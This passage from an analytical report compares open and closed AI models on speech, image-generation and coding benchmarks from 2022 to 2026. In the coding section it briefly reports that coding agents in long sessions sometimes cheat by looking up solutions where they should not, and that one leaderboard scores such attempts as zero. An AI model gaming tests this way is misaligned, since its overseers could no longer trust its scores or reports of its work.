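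The ceiling argument therefore fails for preference. Closed developers can keep making voices clearer, more expressive and better suited to the text, and open models may trail for as long as that continues. The argument is much stronger for deception, because a cloned voice only has to be as believable as the real speaker, however much closed models improve. An open model could remain 100 points behind in the arena and still fool a listener on the telephone, where poor sound quality would hide many of the digital flaws that made older open models detectable.

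## Has the gap closed in image generation?

Open image models almost caught up with closed ones in early 2025, but the gap has widened since then. Scores on the Artificial Analysis image arena imply that in February 2025 voters would have chosen the best closed model over the best open one 56% of the time. By September 2026 the figure was 72%, higher than the figure for speech. Most of the change came in two jumps, the first when OpenAI built image generation into one of its language models in March 2025, and the second when it released an image model that can reason before it draws in April 2026. Open models are still easier to adapt to a particular style, person or layout, which matters a great deal to professional users, but arena votes do not measure this.

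### How a model draws

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. During training, the developer adds random noise to a captioned picture, and the network learns to estimate that noise. After training on enough pictures, it can remove noise from an image at any stage between pure noise and a finished picture. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's written prompt. Most of these models work on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels, which saves computation (University of Virginia, 2026). A decoder then restores the full picture.

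Flow matching is a newer variant, which the FLUX models use. It mixes picture and noise in a simple proportion:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tn

Here x is the picture, n is the noise, and t runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). As t grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from picture to noise, in the direction n − x. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and learns to predict that direction. To generate a picture, the program starts at t = 1 and moves the opposite way. One step would be enough if the prediction were perfect, but the same noise could come from many different pictures, so the network can only predict an average direction. The program therefore takes a short step, computes a new prediction and repeats. In tests of Black Forest Labs' open model *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the base version took 50 steps, and a version trained to take longer steps took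 16.

A large multimodal model handles both text and pictures in one network. Some of these models generate a picture the way a language model generates text, one token at a time. Each token represents a small part of the picture, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels. The network that produces the picture has also learned facts, spelling and how to follow instructions, and it can write a plan before it draws. For a poster about the water cycle, it can first decide on the stages and the wording and position of each label. Diffusion models can gain some of this ability from a separate language model that expands a short prompt into a detailed one, a step that Black Forest Labs offers in its online service.

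### From Stable Diffusion to FLUX.1

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was the first open image generator to reach a mass audience. Its closed rivals were OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, a subscription service. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* still includes many early models alongside those released up to September 2026, and it scores them all on one scale, with FLUX.2 [dev] fixed at 1,000 points. The table below uses the leaderboard's scores and release dates.

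| Date | Best closed model | Best open model | Level gap | Closed model's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | DALL·E 2, 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, 548 | −6 | 49% |
| December 2023 | Midjourney v6, 874 | Stable Diffusion XL, 677 | 197 | 76% |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 [pro], 890 | FLUX.1 [dev], 841 | 49 | 57% |
| February 2025 | Imagen 3, 915 | Infinity 8B, 874 | 41 | 56% |
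| April 2025 | GPT Image 1, 1,010 | Infinity 8B, 874 | 136 | 69% |
| September 2025 | Seedream 4.0, 1,028 | HunyuanImage 3.0, 944 | 84 | 62% |
| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro, 1,100 | FLUX.2 [dev], 1,000 | 100 | 64% |
| April 2026 | GPT Image 2, 1,171 | FLUX.2 [dev], 1,000 | 171 | 73% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1,195 | Qwen-Image-2.1, 1,035 | 160 | 72% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 87 points behind DALL·E 2 in October 2022, and version 2.1 tied with DALL·E 2 in December. This tie is the least reliable entry because the oldest Midjourney model on the list is version 6, from December 2023, so the list may be missing the best closed model of 2022.

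Closed models pulled well ahead in 2023. Stable Diffusion XL scored 677 in July, DALL·E 3 scored 776 two months later, and Midjourney v6 scored 874 in December. The open model Playground v2.5 matched DALL·E 3 after five months, in February 2024, but was still 98 points behind Midjourney. This order is consistent with reports from the time. When Artificial Analysis opened its image arena in 2024, *Image Generators in the Arena* described Midjourney v6 as ahead of more than a dozen other models.

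FLUX.1 removed most of that gap in August 2024. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, was a new company. Willison (2024) noted in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API* that its founders included members of the team behind Stable Diffusion. The downloadable FLUX.1 [dev] came within 33 points of Midjourney v6 and within 49 of Black Forest Labs' own closed model. Infinity 8B, an open model from ByteDance, narrowed the gap slightly more in February 2025.

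### What reopened the gap

In March 2025 OpenAI let GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, generate pictures. The feature quickly went viral, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*, and in April OpenAI offered the same technology to developers as GPT Image 1. GPT Image 1 scored 95 points more than the previous leader, Google's Imagen 3. In the previous 14 months, the highest score by a closed model had risen by only 41 points. The gap between closed and open models more than tripled. FLUX.2 [dev] had come within 10 points of GPT Image 1's score by November 2025, but no open model passed it until Ideogram 4.0 in June 2026.

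The size and timing of the jump suggest that moving image generation into a large language model caused it, but this design alone cannot explain the gap. HunyuanImage 3.0, an open model that the Chinese company Tencent released in September 2025, is also built on a language model and can reason about a prompt. Yet it scored 56 points lower than FLUX.2 [dev], a flow-matching model. The quality of the underlying language model, the computing power and the training data probably also matter. OpenAI has published too little about its image models for outsiders to tell how much each factor contributed.

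Alibaba's Qwen-Image was the first strong open release after the jump. *Qwen-Image* (Willison, 2025) describes it as a diffusion model with 20 billion parameters, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba had focused on text inside images, one of GPT-4o's strengths. Voters still rated it 122 points below GPT Image 1, which implies it would win a third of head-to-head votes.

### Did an open model lead in October 2025?

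HunyuanImage 3.0 reached first place on LMArena, a large voting site now called Arena. *Tencent's open-source image model tops global AI list* (Li, 2025) reported that it ranked first among 26 models on 5 October, a week after the model's release, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana. Pandaily's *Tencent's Open-Source Hunyuan Image 3.0...* (2025) described the result as preliminary.

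The lead did not last. Google released Nano Banana Pro in November and OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 in December. On 19 January 2026, according to Arena (2026), an OpenAI model led with 1,238 points. Tencent's model was eighth with 1,150, still the best score of any open model. The leader would be expected to win 62% of votes against it, given the 88-point gap, and 65% against Alibaba's model, which scored 1,133 and was the best under a fully permissive licence.

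HunyuanImage 3.0 would not have led on Artificial Analysis' scale. Its downloadable version scored 944, behind both Seedream 4.0, a closed ByteDance model from the same month, and the older GPT Image 1. A version on Tencent's cloud service scored 985, which would also have been too low to lead. Artificial Analysis and LMArena have different voters and prompts, so an open model can be first on one and well behind on the other. The October result shows that HunyuanImage 3.0 was competitive with the best closed models among LMArena voters that week, but it is weak evidence that the gap had closed.

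### GPT-Image-2

FLUX.2 [dev] raised the highest score for an open model to 1,000 in November 2025. Alibaba's Z-Image Turbo followed in December and scored only 941, but Artificial Analysis lists its price as $5 per thousand images, compared with $133 for GPT Image 1.5 at its high setting. Neither model narrowed the gap with the best closed models, because Nano Banana Pro also came out in November and scored 100 points more than FLUX.2.

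The next jump came in April 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, called Images 2.0 in ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reported that it took first place in every category on Arena within 12 hours. It scored 1,512, 242 points above Google's second-place Nano Banana 2, which was the largest lead in the site's history. A lead of that size means winning 80% of votes between the two models. For most of 2026 before then, Google and OpenAI had traded first place by narrow margins.

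OpenAI said it had rebuilt the design from scratch and called the result a "GPT for images", according to index.vn. Paying users could turn on a thinking mode that could search the web and produce several pictures from one prompt. A model that can look up facts and plan a layout before drawing should do better on diagrams, posters and other pictures whose details must be consistent. The launch reports do not show how much of the lead came from reasoning and how much from better drawing.

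Later scores show a much smaller lead. Around June, Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2 at 1,339 and Nano Banana 2 at 1,255, an 84-point gap that implies GPT Image 2 would win 62% of votes between the two. On the firm's September list, the gap was 47 points. On Arena's commercial design ranking of 21 November, GPT-Image-2 at its medium setting was 120 points ahead of Nano Banana 2 with web search. The settings and prompts differ, but all these gaps are at most half the launch-day lead. The later figures are a better guide because a rating from the first 12 hours rests on few votes.

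Ratings can also change without any change to the models. In June the best open model on Artificial Analysis' arena was NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, 109 points behind GPT Image 2. By September the gap between them was 178 points, which raises the closed model's expected share of votes in a direct comparison from 65% to 74%. The published margins of error are below 10 points, so chance does not explain the increase. Artificial Analysis probably changed its voters, its prompts or its calculation.

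Arena made a similar change early in 2026, after finding that about 15% of prompts were not proper image requests. Some asked for a video or a written résumé, and others were random text. Votes on such prompts are a poor measure of the models, so they pull all scores closer together. Removing these prompts raised the scores of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Part of the increase in the gap on Arena since January therefore comes from better measurement.

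For these reasons, a change of 20 or 30 points between two dates means little. Larger changes are more reliable. The gap on Artificial Analysis' scale grew from 41 points to 136 when GPT Image 1 arrived, and the gap was wide on both sites in the autumn of 2026.

### The latest scores

By late 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft held the top places, and several other companies' closed models ranked well above the best open one. The best open model on both arenas was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, from September. OpenAI launched its Images 2.5 models on 8 September. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools.

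Arena gives the best open model's score as a percentage of the leader's, but only the difference in points is meaningful. In the art ranking of 29 November, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led with 1,422 points, and Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open model, scored 86% of that, or about 1,223. With a gap of roughly 200 points, the closed model would win 76% of votes between the two.

The lag has also grown. HunyuanImage 3.0 came out in September 2025, five months after a closed model had passed its Artificial Analysis score. The lag was seven months for FLUX.2 [dev] and ten months for Qwen-Image-2.1, counting from Nano Banana Pro. Ten months matches the longest recent estimates for language models.

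Two open releases came too late for Artificial Analysis' September list. Black Forest Labs published the weights of one, FLUX 3 Image Klein, on 15 October. In the company's own tests, this small model ranked first among open models, including Qwen-Image-2.1, and scored 91 points more than FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. Adding 91 to the older model's arena score gives 1,032, which would put the new model level with Qwen-Image-2.1 and far from the frontier. The company also reported that the model beat two closed models, Ideogram V4.5 and FLUX.2 [pro], though FLUX.2 [pro] was 193 points behind the leader in September.

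NVIDIA released the other model, Nemotron-Labs-Image, on 25 November. It has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* that it generates images token by token, unlike most widely used open image models. Its licence allows only non-commercial research and evaluation.

### Photographs, lettering, complex prompts and edits

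Arena sorts prompts into seven overlapping categories. The most common is photographic and cinematic pictures, with about 43% of prompts. Arena ranks editing separately. The table gives the gap in five of these rankings. Arena published the November scores for open models only as rounded percentages, so the gaps for that month could be off by about 7 points.

| Ranking | Best closed score | Best open score | Level gap | Closed model's expected share of votes |
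|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, photographic pictures, 9 April 2026 | 1,266 | 1,152 | 114 | 66% |
| Arena, text in pictures, 9 April 2026 | 1,292 | 1,161 | 131 | 68% |
| Arena, editing, 16 November 2026 | 1,519 | about 1,367 | about 152 | 71% |
| Arena, commercial design, 21 November 2026 | 1,420 | about 1,235 | about 185 | 74% |
| Arena, art, 29 November 2026 | 1,422 | about 1,223 | about 199 | 76% |

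In April 2026, open image models were only slightly further behind closed ones on text than on photographs, although lettering had long been an obvious weakness of image models. These results predate GPT-Image-2, and closed developers have kept improving text rendering. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported in August that the company's new model gained 91 points over its predecessor on text and 79 overall.

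The best open model also depends on the task. In April, the top open model was Tencent's for photographs and Black Forest Labs' for text. In January, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits, while FLUX.2 [dev] did well on design, art and text but poorly on portraits. Someone who can switch between open models therefore loses less quality than someone who has to use one for everything.

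Votes are a poor test of whether a model followed a complicated prompt, since a voter may prefer the prettier picture and overlook that it has five chairs instead of six. Benchmarks such as GenEval test directly whether the picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. NVIDIA reported better results than GPT Image 2 on GenEval and several other benchmarks, including BizGenEval, where it scored 86.0 against 83.2. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), pointed out that these were the best results of a complete framework, and that the downloadable generator is only one part of it. GPT Image 2 also scored higher on two tests, GenEval2 and Qwen-Image-Bench. The results are good evidence that other companies can build a system that follows prompts as well as GPT Image 2, but not that anyone can download such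 a system.

The gap has fluctuated most in image editing. According to LMArena's *Image Edit Arena* (2026), the best open model was 165 points behind the leader on 9 January 2026. By 25 February, a new Tencent model, probably HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct, had cut the gap by over 40%, to 94 points. A new OpenAI model then took the lead, and by 22 May the gap was 165 points again.

Even with an average advantage of this size, closed models can lose to an open one on a particular task. *GenAI Image Editing Showdown* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which Shaun Pedicini gave seven models 12 editing tasks. Only Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model, managed to remove all the brown sweets from a glass bowl, although the test included closed models from OpenAI, Google and ByteDance.

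### Keeping the best version back

Some developers have stronger image models than the ones they give away. Black Forest Labs has worked this way since it started. The smallest and fastest version of its FLUX.1 model, [schnell], is free for any use. The [dev] version is free to download for non-commercial use, and the company sells [pro] only as a service. Willison described this arrangement as a potentially workable business model. On Artificial Analysis' scale, [schnell] scored 803, [dev] 841 and [pro] 890.

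The company distilled [dev] from [pro], meaning that it trained [dev] on the stronger model's output. *Out of the Black Forest* describes tests by the company in which [dev] was only 16 points behind [pro] on visual quality. In Arena voting, the difference was 49 points.

Black Forest Labs calls its approach "open core" and kept it for FLUX.2. heise's *FLUX.2* lists [pro] and [flex] as available only through the company and its partners, and [dev], with 32 billion parameters, as a download. This time the model hobbyists can download scored almost as well as the closed ones. FLUX.2 [dev] scored 1,000, two points less than [pro] and 27 less than [flex]. The strongest FLUX.2 model that a business can use freely without a paid licence is the small [klein] 4B, which scored 861. That is 166 points behind [flex], slightly more than the gap between the best open and the best closed model in September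 2026.

Alibaba has also become more restrictive with its image models. It released Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-2512 under Apache 2.0, and VentureBeat presented the latter as an alternative to Google's Nano Banana Pro that even large companies could use freely. Qwen-Image-2.0 appeared in early 2026 without weights, though The Decoder reported that most users expected them to follow. As of September, Artificial Analysis still did not list it as open. Its successor, Qwen-Image-2.1, has open weights, but gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1...* (2026) reported that commercial use requires a separate licence. Alibaba's closed Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, released in July, scored 53 points higher than Qwen-Image-2.1.

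A company that requires Apache 2.0 may therefore be best off staying with Qwen-Image-2512. Artificial Analysis appears to list it as Qwen Image Max 2512, with 998 points. The closed leader would win 76% of votes against it, compared with 72% against Qwen-Image-2.1.

### What people can do with the weights

Arena voters compare unmodified models on single prompts. Many people who download a model want to change it first, for instance so that it draws one character in every scene of a comic or follows a company's house style. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is the table of weights in one layer, the adapted layer uses

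W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. A hobbyist can often train a correction this small on a few dozen pictures with a single graphics card, then share it as a separate file.

ControlNet gives users control over composition. It is a trained copy of part of the image model that takes a picture as input, such as a pencil outline, a depth map or a posed stick figure, and feeds what it extracts into the original network, whose weights stay fixed. An architect can supply the outline of a building and try twenty facades, and the building will keep roughly the same shape in each picture. Even the best closed model would have trouble placing each window from a text prompt alone.

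Both methods need access to the weights. A closed service can offer its own versions, but its customers cannot build others. Volunteers often build these tools for open models. ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image Family* lists community LoRAs and ControlNets for Alibaba's model. Black Forest Labs released a base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein for fine-tuning, and two sets of training tools supported it from the first day. The model can also confine an edit to a box that the user draws. A compressed version runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory, so a studio can keep unreleased designs on its own machines. Access to the weights also makes it hard to stop people from adapting open models to produce abusive images.

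Closed models have taken over some of this work. OpenAI says Images 2.5 is better at preserving the subjects in users' reference photos, so a few photos may now be enough for jobs that used to need a LoRA. Reference photos are probably less useful for a style that takes hundreds of examples to convey, or for a pose that has to be exact. In those cases, a fine-tuned open model may well beat a closed model that ranks 160 points higher, but a studio would have to test both on its own material to know.

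## How far behind are open models in code?

On well-known public coding tests, the best open models of 2026 came within a few points of the best closed ones. The gap is usually larger on tests with unpublished problems. On PortBench, a US government test, the leading open model of June 2026 scored 42%, while the closed GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Some of that gap is probably due to open models being weaker on unfamiliar work. But several closed models also did far worse on PortBench than on a public test, so the gap cannot all come from open developers training on known problems.

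### From single functions to long sessions

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained further on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems they had written themselves. Each problem describes what a small Python function should do. The model writes the function, and a program checks it on test cases. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-J, an open model from the volunteer group EleutherAI, solved 11.4%.

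Codex did much better with more attempts. Given 100 tries at each problem, it solved 70.2% of them at least once. Researchers call the share solved within k attempts pass@k. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. A model that succeeds in two of four attempts has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@2 of 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

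Open models improved steadily on HumanEval. StarCoder, from a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, scored about 34% in May 2023. Meta's Code Llama reached 54% that August, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March. By the middle of 2024 the best open and closed models both scored around 90%, and HumanEval could no longer be used to tell them apart.

Its problems were also unlike most programming, which involves changing existing software. SWE-bench, from October 2023, consists of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 public Python projects. For each one, the model has to edit the project's code so that its tests pass. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved under 2%. SWE-bench Verified is a smaller set that people checked for fairness, and SWE-bench Pro requires longer fixes, usually across several files.

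To make such repairs, a model needs a harness, the software that lets it read files, run commands and try again. With a good harness, models can now work for an hour or more on one task. The DeepSWE benchmark, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 public projects. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard of 20 June, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took an average of 88 steps and wrote 119,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task. Another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, gives a model a command line and a job to finish there.

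Longer sessions also give a model more chances to cheat, for instance by finding the solution somewhere it should not look. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* scores such attempts as zero and separately reports how often they occur.

### Why general models replaced code models

Codex, StarCoder and Code Llama were built specifically for programming. StarCoder had 15.5 billion parameters and was trained almost entirely on code. A model of that size was good at finishing a line or writing a short function. But GPT-4, a general-purpose model, beat all three on HumanEval. OpenAI withdrew Codex in the month GPT-4 came out and directed Codex users to a general chat model.

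Longer tasks increased the advantage of general models. People write bug reports in ordinary language, often without knowing what went wrong, and the model has to choose the fix that will cause the fewest problems. Knowledge of the business can matter as much as knowledge of the programming language. Code also suits reinforcement learning especially well, because a computer can check the result. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers can therefore add coding skill to a strong general model and sell the same model for other work.

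Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports scores for a single set of weights on coding, office work, scientific questions and pictures. The model has about 180 times as many parameters as StarCoder and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, has the same base, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the newer model's gains to much more reinforcement learning, carried out jointly on hundreds of kinds of task. Companies still release coding models such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.7 Code, but these are general models tuned for programming.

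This makes catching up in code expensive. In speech, a model with 82 million parameters could come close to the frontier. A company that wants to lead in code now has to train something close to the best general model in the world, and it falls behind whenever a rival releases a better one. In October 2026, K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The index combines ten tests, including two of coding, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By 4 December, after new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

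### The public scores of 2026

In April, two Chinese open models were already close to the frontier in building websites. On Arena's web-development ranking of 26 April, Kimi K2.6 scored 1,529, behind Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which is also open, and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 scored 1,565, which implies it would win 55% of votes against K2.6.

Results on code repair were similar. Moonshot AI's announcement of its model, *Kimi K2.6*, listed SWE-bench Pro among its main coding tests. CodeAgentBench, a hobby project, ran 151 of that benchmark's tasks itself, with three attempts at each, and published the scores in *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026). The best entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, solved 37.7% at least once. K2.6 ranked fifth, with 54 tasks, or 36%.

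The table gives later results on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and shows who produced each score.

| Test | Open model | Closed models | Who produced the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, June | GLM-5.2, 46% | Fable 5, 70%; GPT-5.5, 67% | Z.ai for its own model, official leaderboard for the others |
| DeepSWE, July | Kimi K3, 67% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 73%; Fable 5, 70% | Official leaderboard |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, June | GLM-5.2, 83% | Fable 5, 88%; Opus 4.8, 85% | Z.ai for its own model, Artificial Analysis for the others |
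| Terminal-Bench 2.1, July | Kimi K3, 88% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 89%; Fable 5, 88% | Moonshot and OpenAI for their own models, Artificial Analysis for Fable 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 66% | Opus 5.5, 66%; GPT-6 Astra, 58% | Moonshot's compilation |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | Sonnet 5.5, 64% | Artificial Analysis |

GLM-5.2 was 24 points behind on DeepSWE in June. A month later, K3 was about 5 points behind the new leader, and its difference from Fable 5 was within the margin of error. K3 also matched GPT-5.5, which was on sale by 1 May. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so the lag on this test was at least 12 weeks.

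Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, confirmed K3.1 Pro's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, giving it a slightly higher score than Moonshot had, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Scores rose from 13% for K3 to 67% for K3.1 Pro in three months. Willison said this was the first time an open or soon-to-be-open model had scored so well against frontier models.

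Most of the comparisons in Moonshot's tables are less reliable. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found from the footnotes to the October announcement that the competitors' scores came from public leaderboards, other companies' reports and Moonshot's own runs. Moonshot had also set its own pass threshold for one test, ProgramBench. The July table for K3 mixes sources in a similar way and no longer includes SWE-bench Pro.

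Safety systems complicate these comparisons too. When a request looks dangerous, some closed services refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. In Moonshot's SWE-Marathon test, Fable 5 switched to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks. K3 scored 42% and Fable 5 scored 35%, but Moonshot says the switching may have lowered Fable 5's score. The difference matters to customers whose work sets off the safety system, but it is weak evidence of which model is the better programmer.

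### Unpublished tests in 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, one of them open, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

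On SWE-bench Verified, a public test, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 54.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 66.7%. The gap was about 12 percentage points, but in relative terms Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks. In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the leading Chinese model. It scored 56.2%, only 1.4 points higher than V3.1, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

Open models did worse on WeirdML, a set of 19 machine-learning problems chosen to be unusual so that a model gains little from having seen standard exercises. The model gets five tries at each problem, and its best one counts. The tester usually repeats this five times and averages the results. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis from the summer of 2025, found that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML. They had still not matched OpenAI's o1-preview 11 months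 after its release, although DeepSeek's R1 had matched some of o1-preview's scores on other benchmarks in just over four months.

The analysis suggests that the gap was not shrinking, but describes its conclusions as tentative because only two catch-up periods were long enough to compare, and one of them had not ended.

### What PortBench found

CAISI's later evaluations included PortBench, a private test it built. The model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. CAISI then runs hidden test cases on the new version, and the score is the highest percentage that it passes. The new program must reproduce the old one's behaviour even in cases the model may not think to check.

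NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, showed that open model trailing GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 points on PortBench. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June, but it scored no better than V4 Pro on PortBench.

| Model | Type | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
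|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73 | 41 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors, and a 95% range extends about twice as far in each direction. That range is roughly 7 to 31 points for the 19-point difference between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 on PortBench, and 22 to 46 points for the difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro. Chance does not explain either gap, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

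CAISI took more care with these tests than most evaluators do. It ran the open models on its own servers, so faults at a hosting company could not lower their scores. To check its setup, it reproduced the developers' results on other benchmarks. It chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. It ran every model in the same simple harness, a repeating loop in which the model reasons, takes an action and receives the result.

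Each model also had a limited budget, counted in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is what the model writes. Unique input counts a piece of text only once, however often the model reads it, while total input counts it every time the harness sends it to the model. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different ones, and the harness sends it 10 million in total. That comes to 515,000 weighted tokens, with 200,000 from output, 115,000 from unique input and 200,000 from total input. This is slightly over the limit for a SWE-bench Verified task, which was 500,000. The limit for PortBench was a million.

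Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. By this measure, the best open model of June was still below the level a closed model had reached in February.

### Real-SWE

Specific Labs, a company that licenses private code from businesses, introduced another unpublished test in September 2026. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks taken from companies' working systems. In one, a billing service has stopped adding tax to its invoices. The model has to discover that some businesses set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service and some charge no tax. It also has to discover that certain customers are exempt whatever the business does. The instructions leave many details for the model to find in the code.

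| Model | Type | Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Codex CLI | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Codex CLI | 16.2% |

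The best open model was 10 points behind the best closed one. K3 was 20 points behind, although it had nearly matched Fable 5.1's predecessor on DeepSWE. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which led DeepSWE in July, came last. K3 did slightly better than a closed model released in the same month, so the result does not show that open models in particular do badly on private code.

The sample is also very small, with ten tasks and eight attempts by each model at each task. Reliably solving one more task would raise a model's score by 10 points, which is the whole gap between GLM 5.3 and Fable 5.1. The margin of error on that gap would be about 15 points if each model's 80 attempts were independent. Attempts at the same task are not independent, so the true margin is larger.

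Most models ran in their own developer's harness, as they would in an office, but GLM 5.3 ran in Anthropic's, so the scores reflect the model and harness together. Specific Labs also has a commercial reason to choose difficult tasks, because low scores make the private code it supplies look valuable, but it has no obvious reason to favour closed models.

### Open against closed, or two companies against the rest?

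Models rank differently on some other tests from late 2026. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, has a test called sudo L7 with 60 tasks that require a senior engineer's judgement. The model must choose a design, notice hidden risks and recognise when correct code should not go into use. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model, scored only 16.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro was ahead of Sonnet 5.5, by a much smaller margin.

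GDPx shows a similar pattern. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including software engineering, and are so difficult that the best model at the benchmark's launch scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported in late November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. The best model from any other company was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 10.9%. The other companies' open models therefore all scored below 10.9%, but so did the rest of their closed models.

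If this pattern is general, the gap on the hardest coding work comes less from closed weights than from something Anthropic and OpenAI have and even Google lacks. Google has plenty of money and computers, so the difference may be better training tasks or experience with professional customers, but these rankings are not enough to test either explanation.

### Why public and private scores differ

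The simplest explanation is contamination, which occurs when test problems end up in training data. Open developers may do less to prevent it. The answers to SWE-bench Verified have been public for years because they are the changes that programmers made to well-known projects.

CAISI's numbers only partly support this. Among the closed models, Opus 4.8 dropped 26 points between the two tests and GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, dropped 32. Among the open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped 30 and GLM-5.2 dropped 34. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same scores on both tests, so V4 Pro's pattern is not unique to open models.

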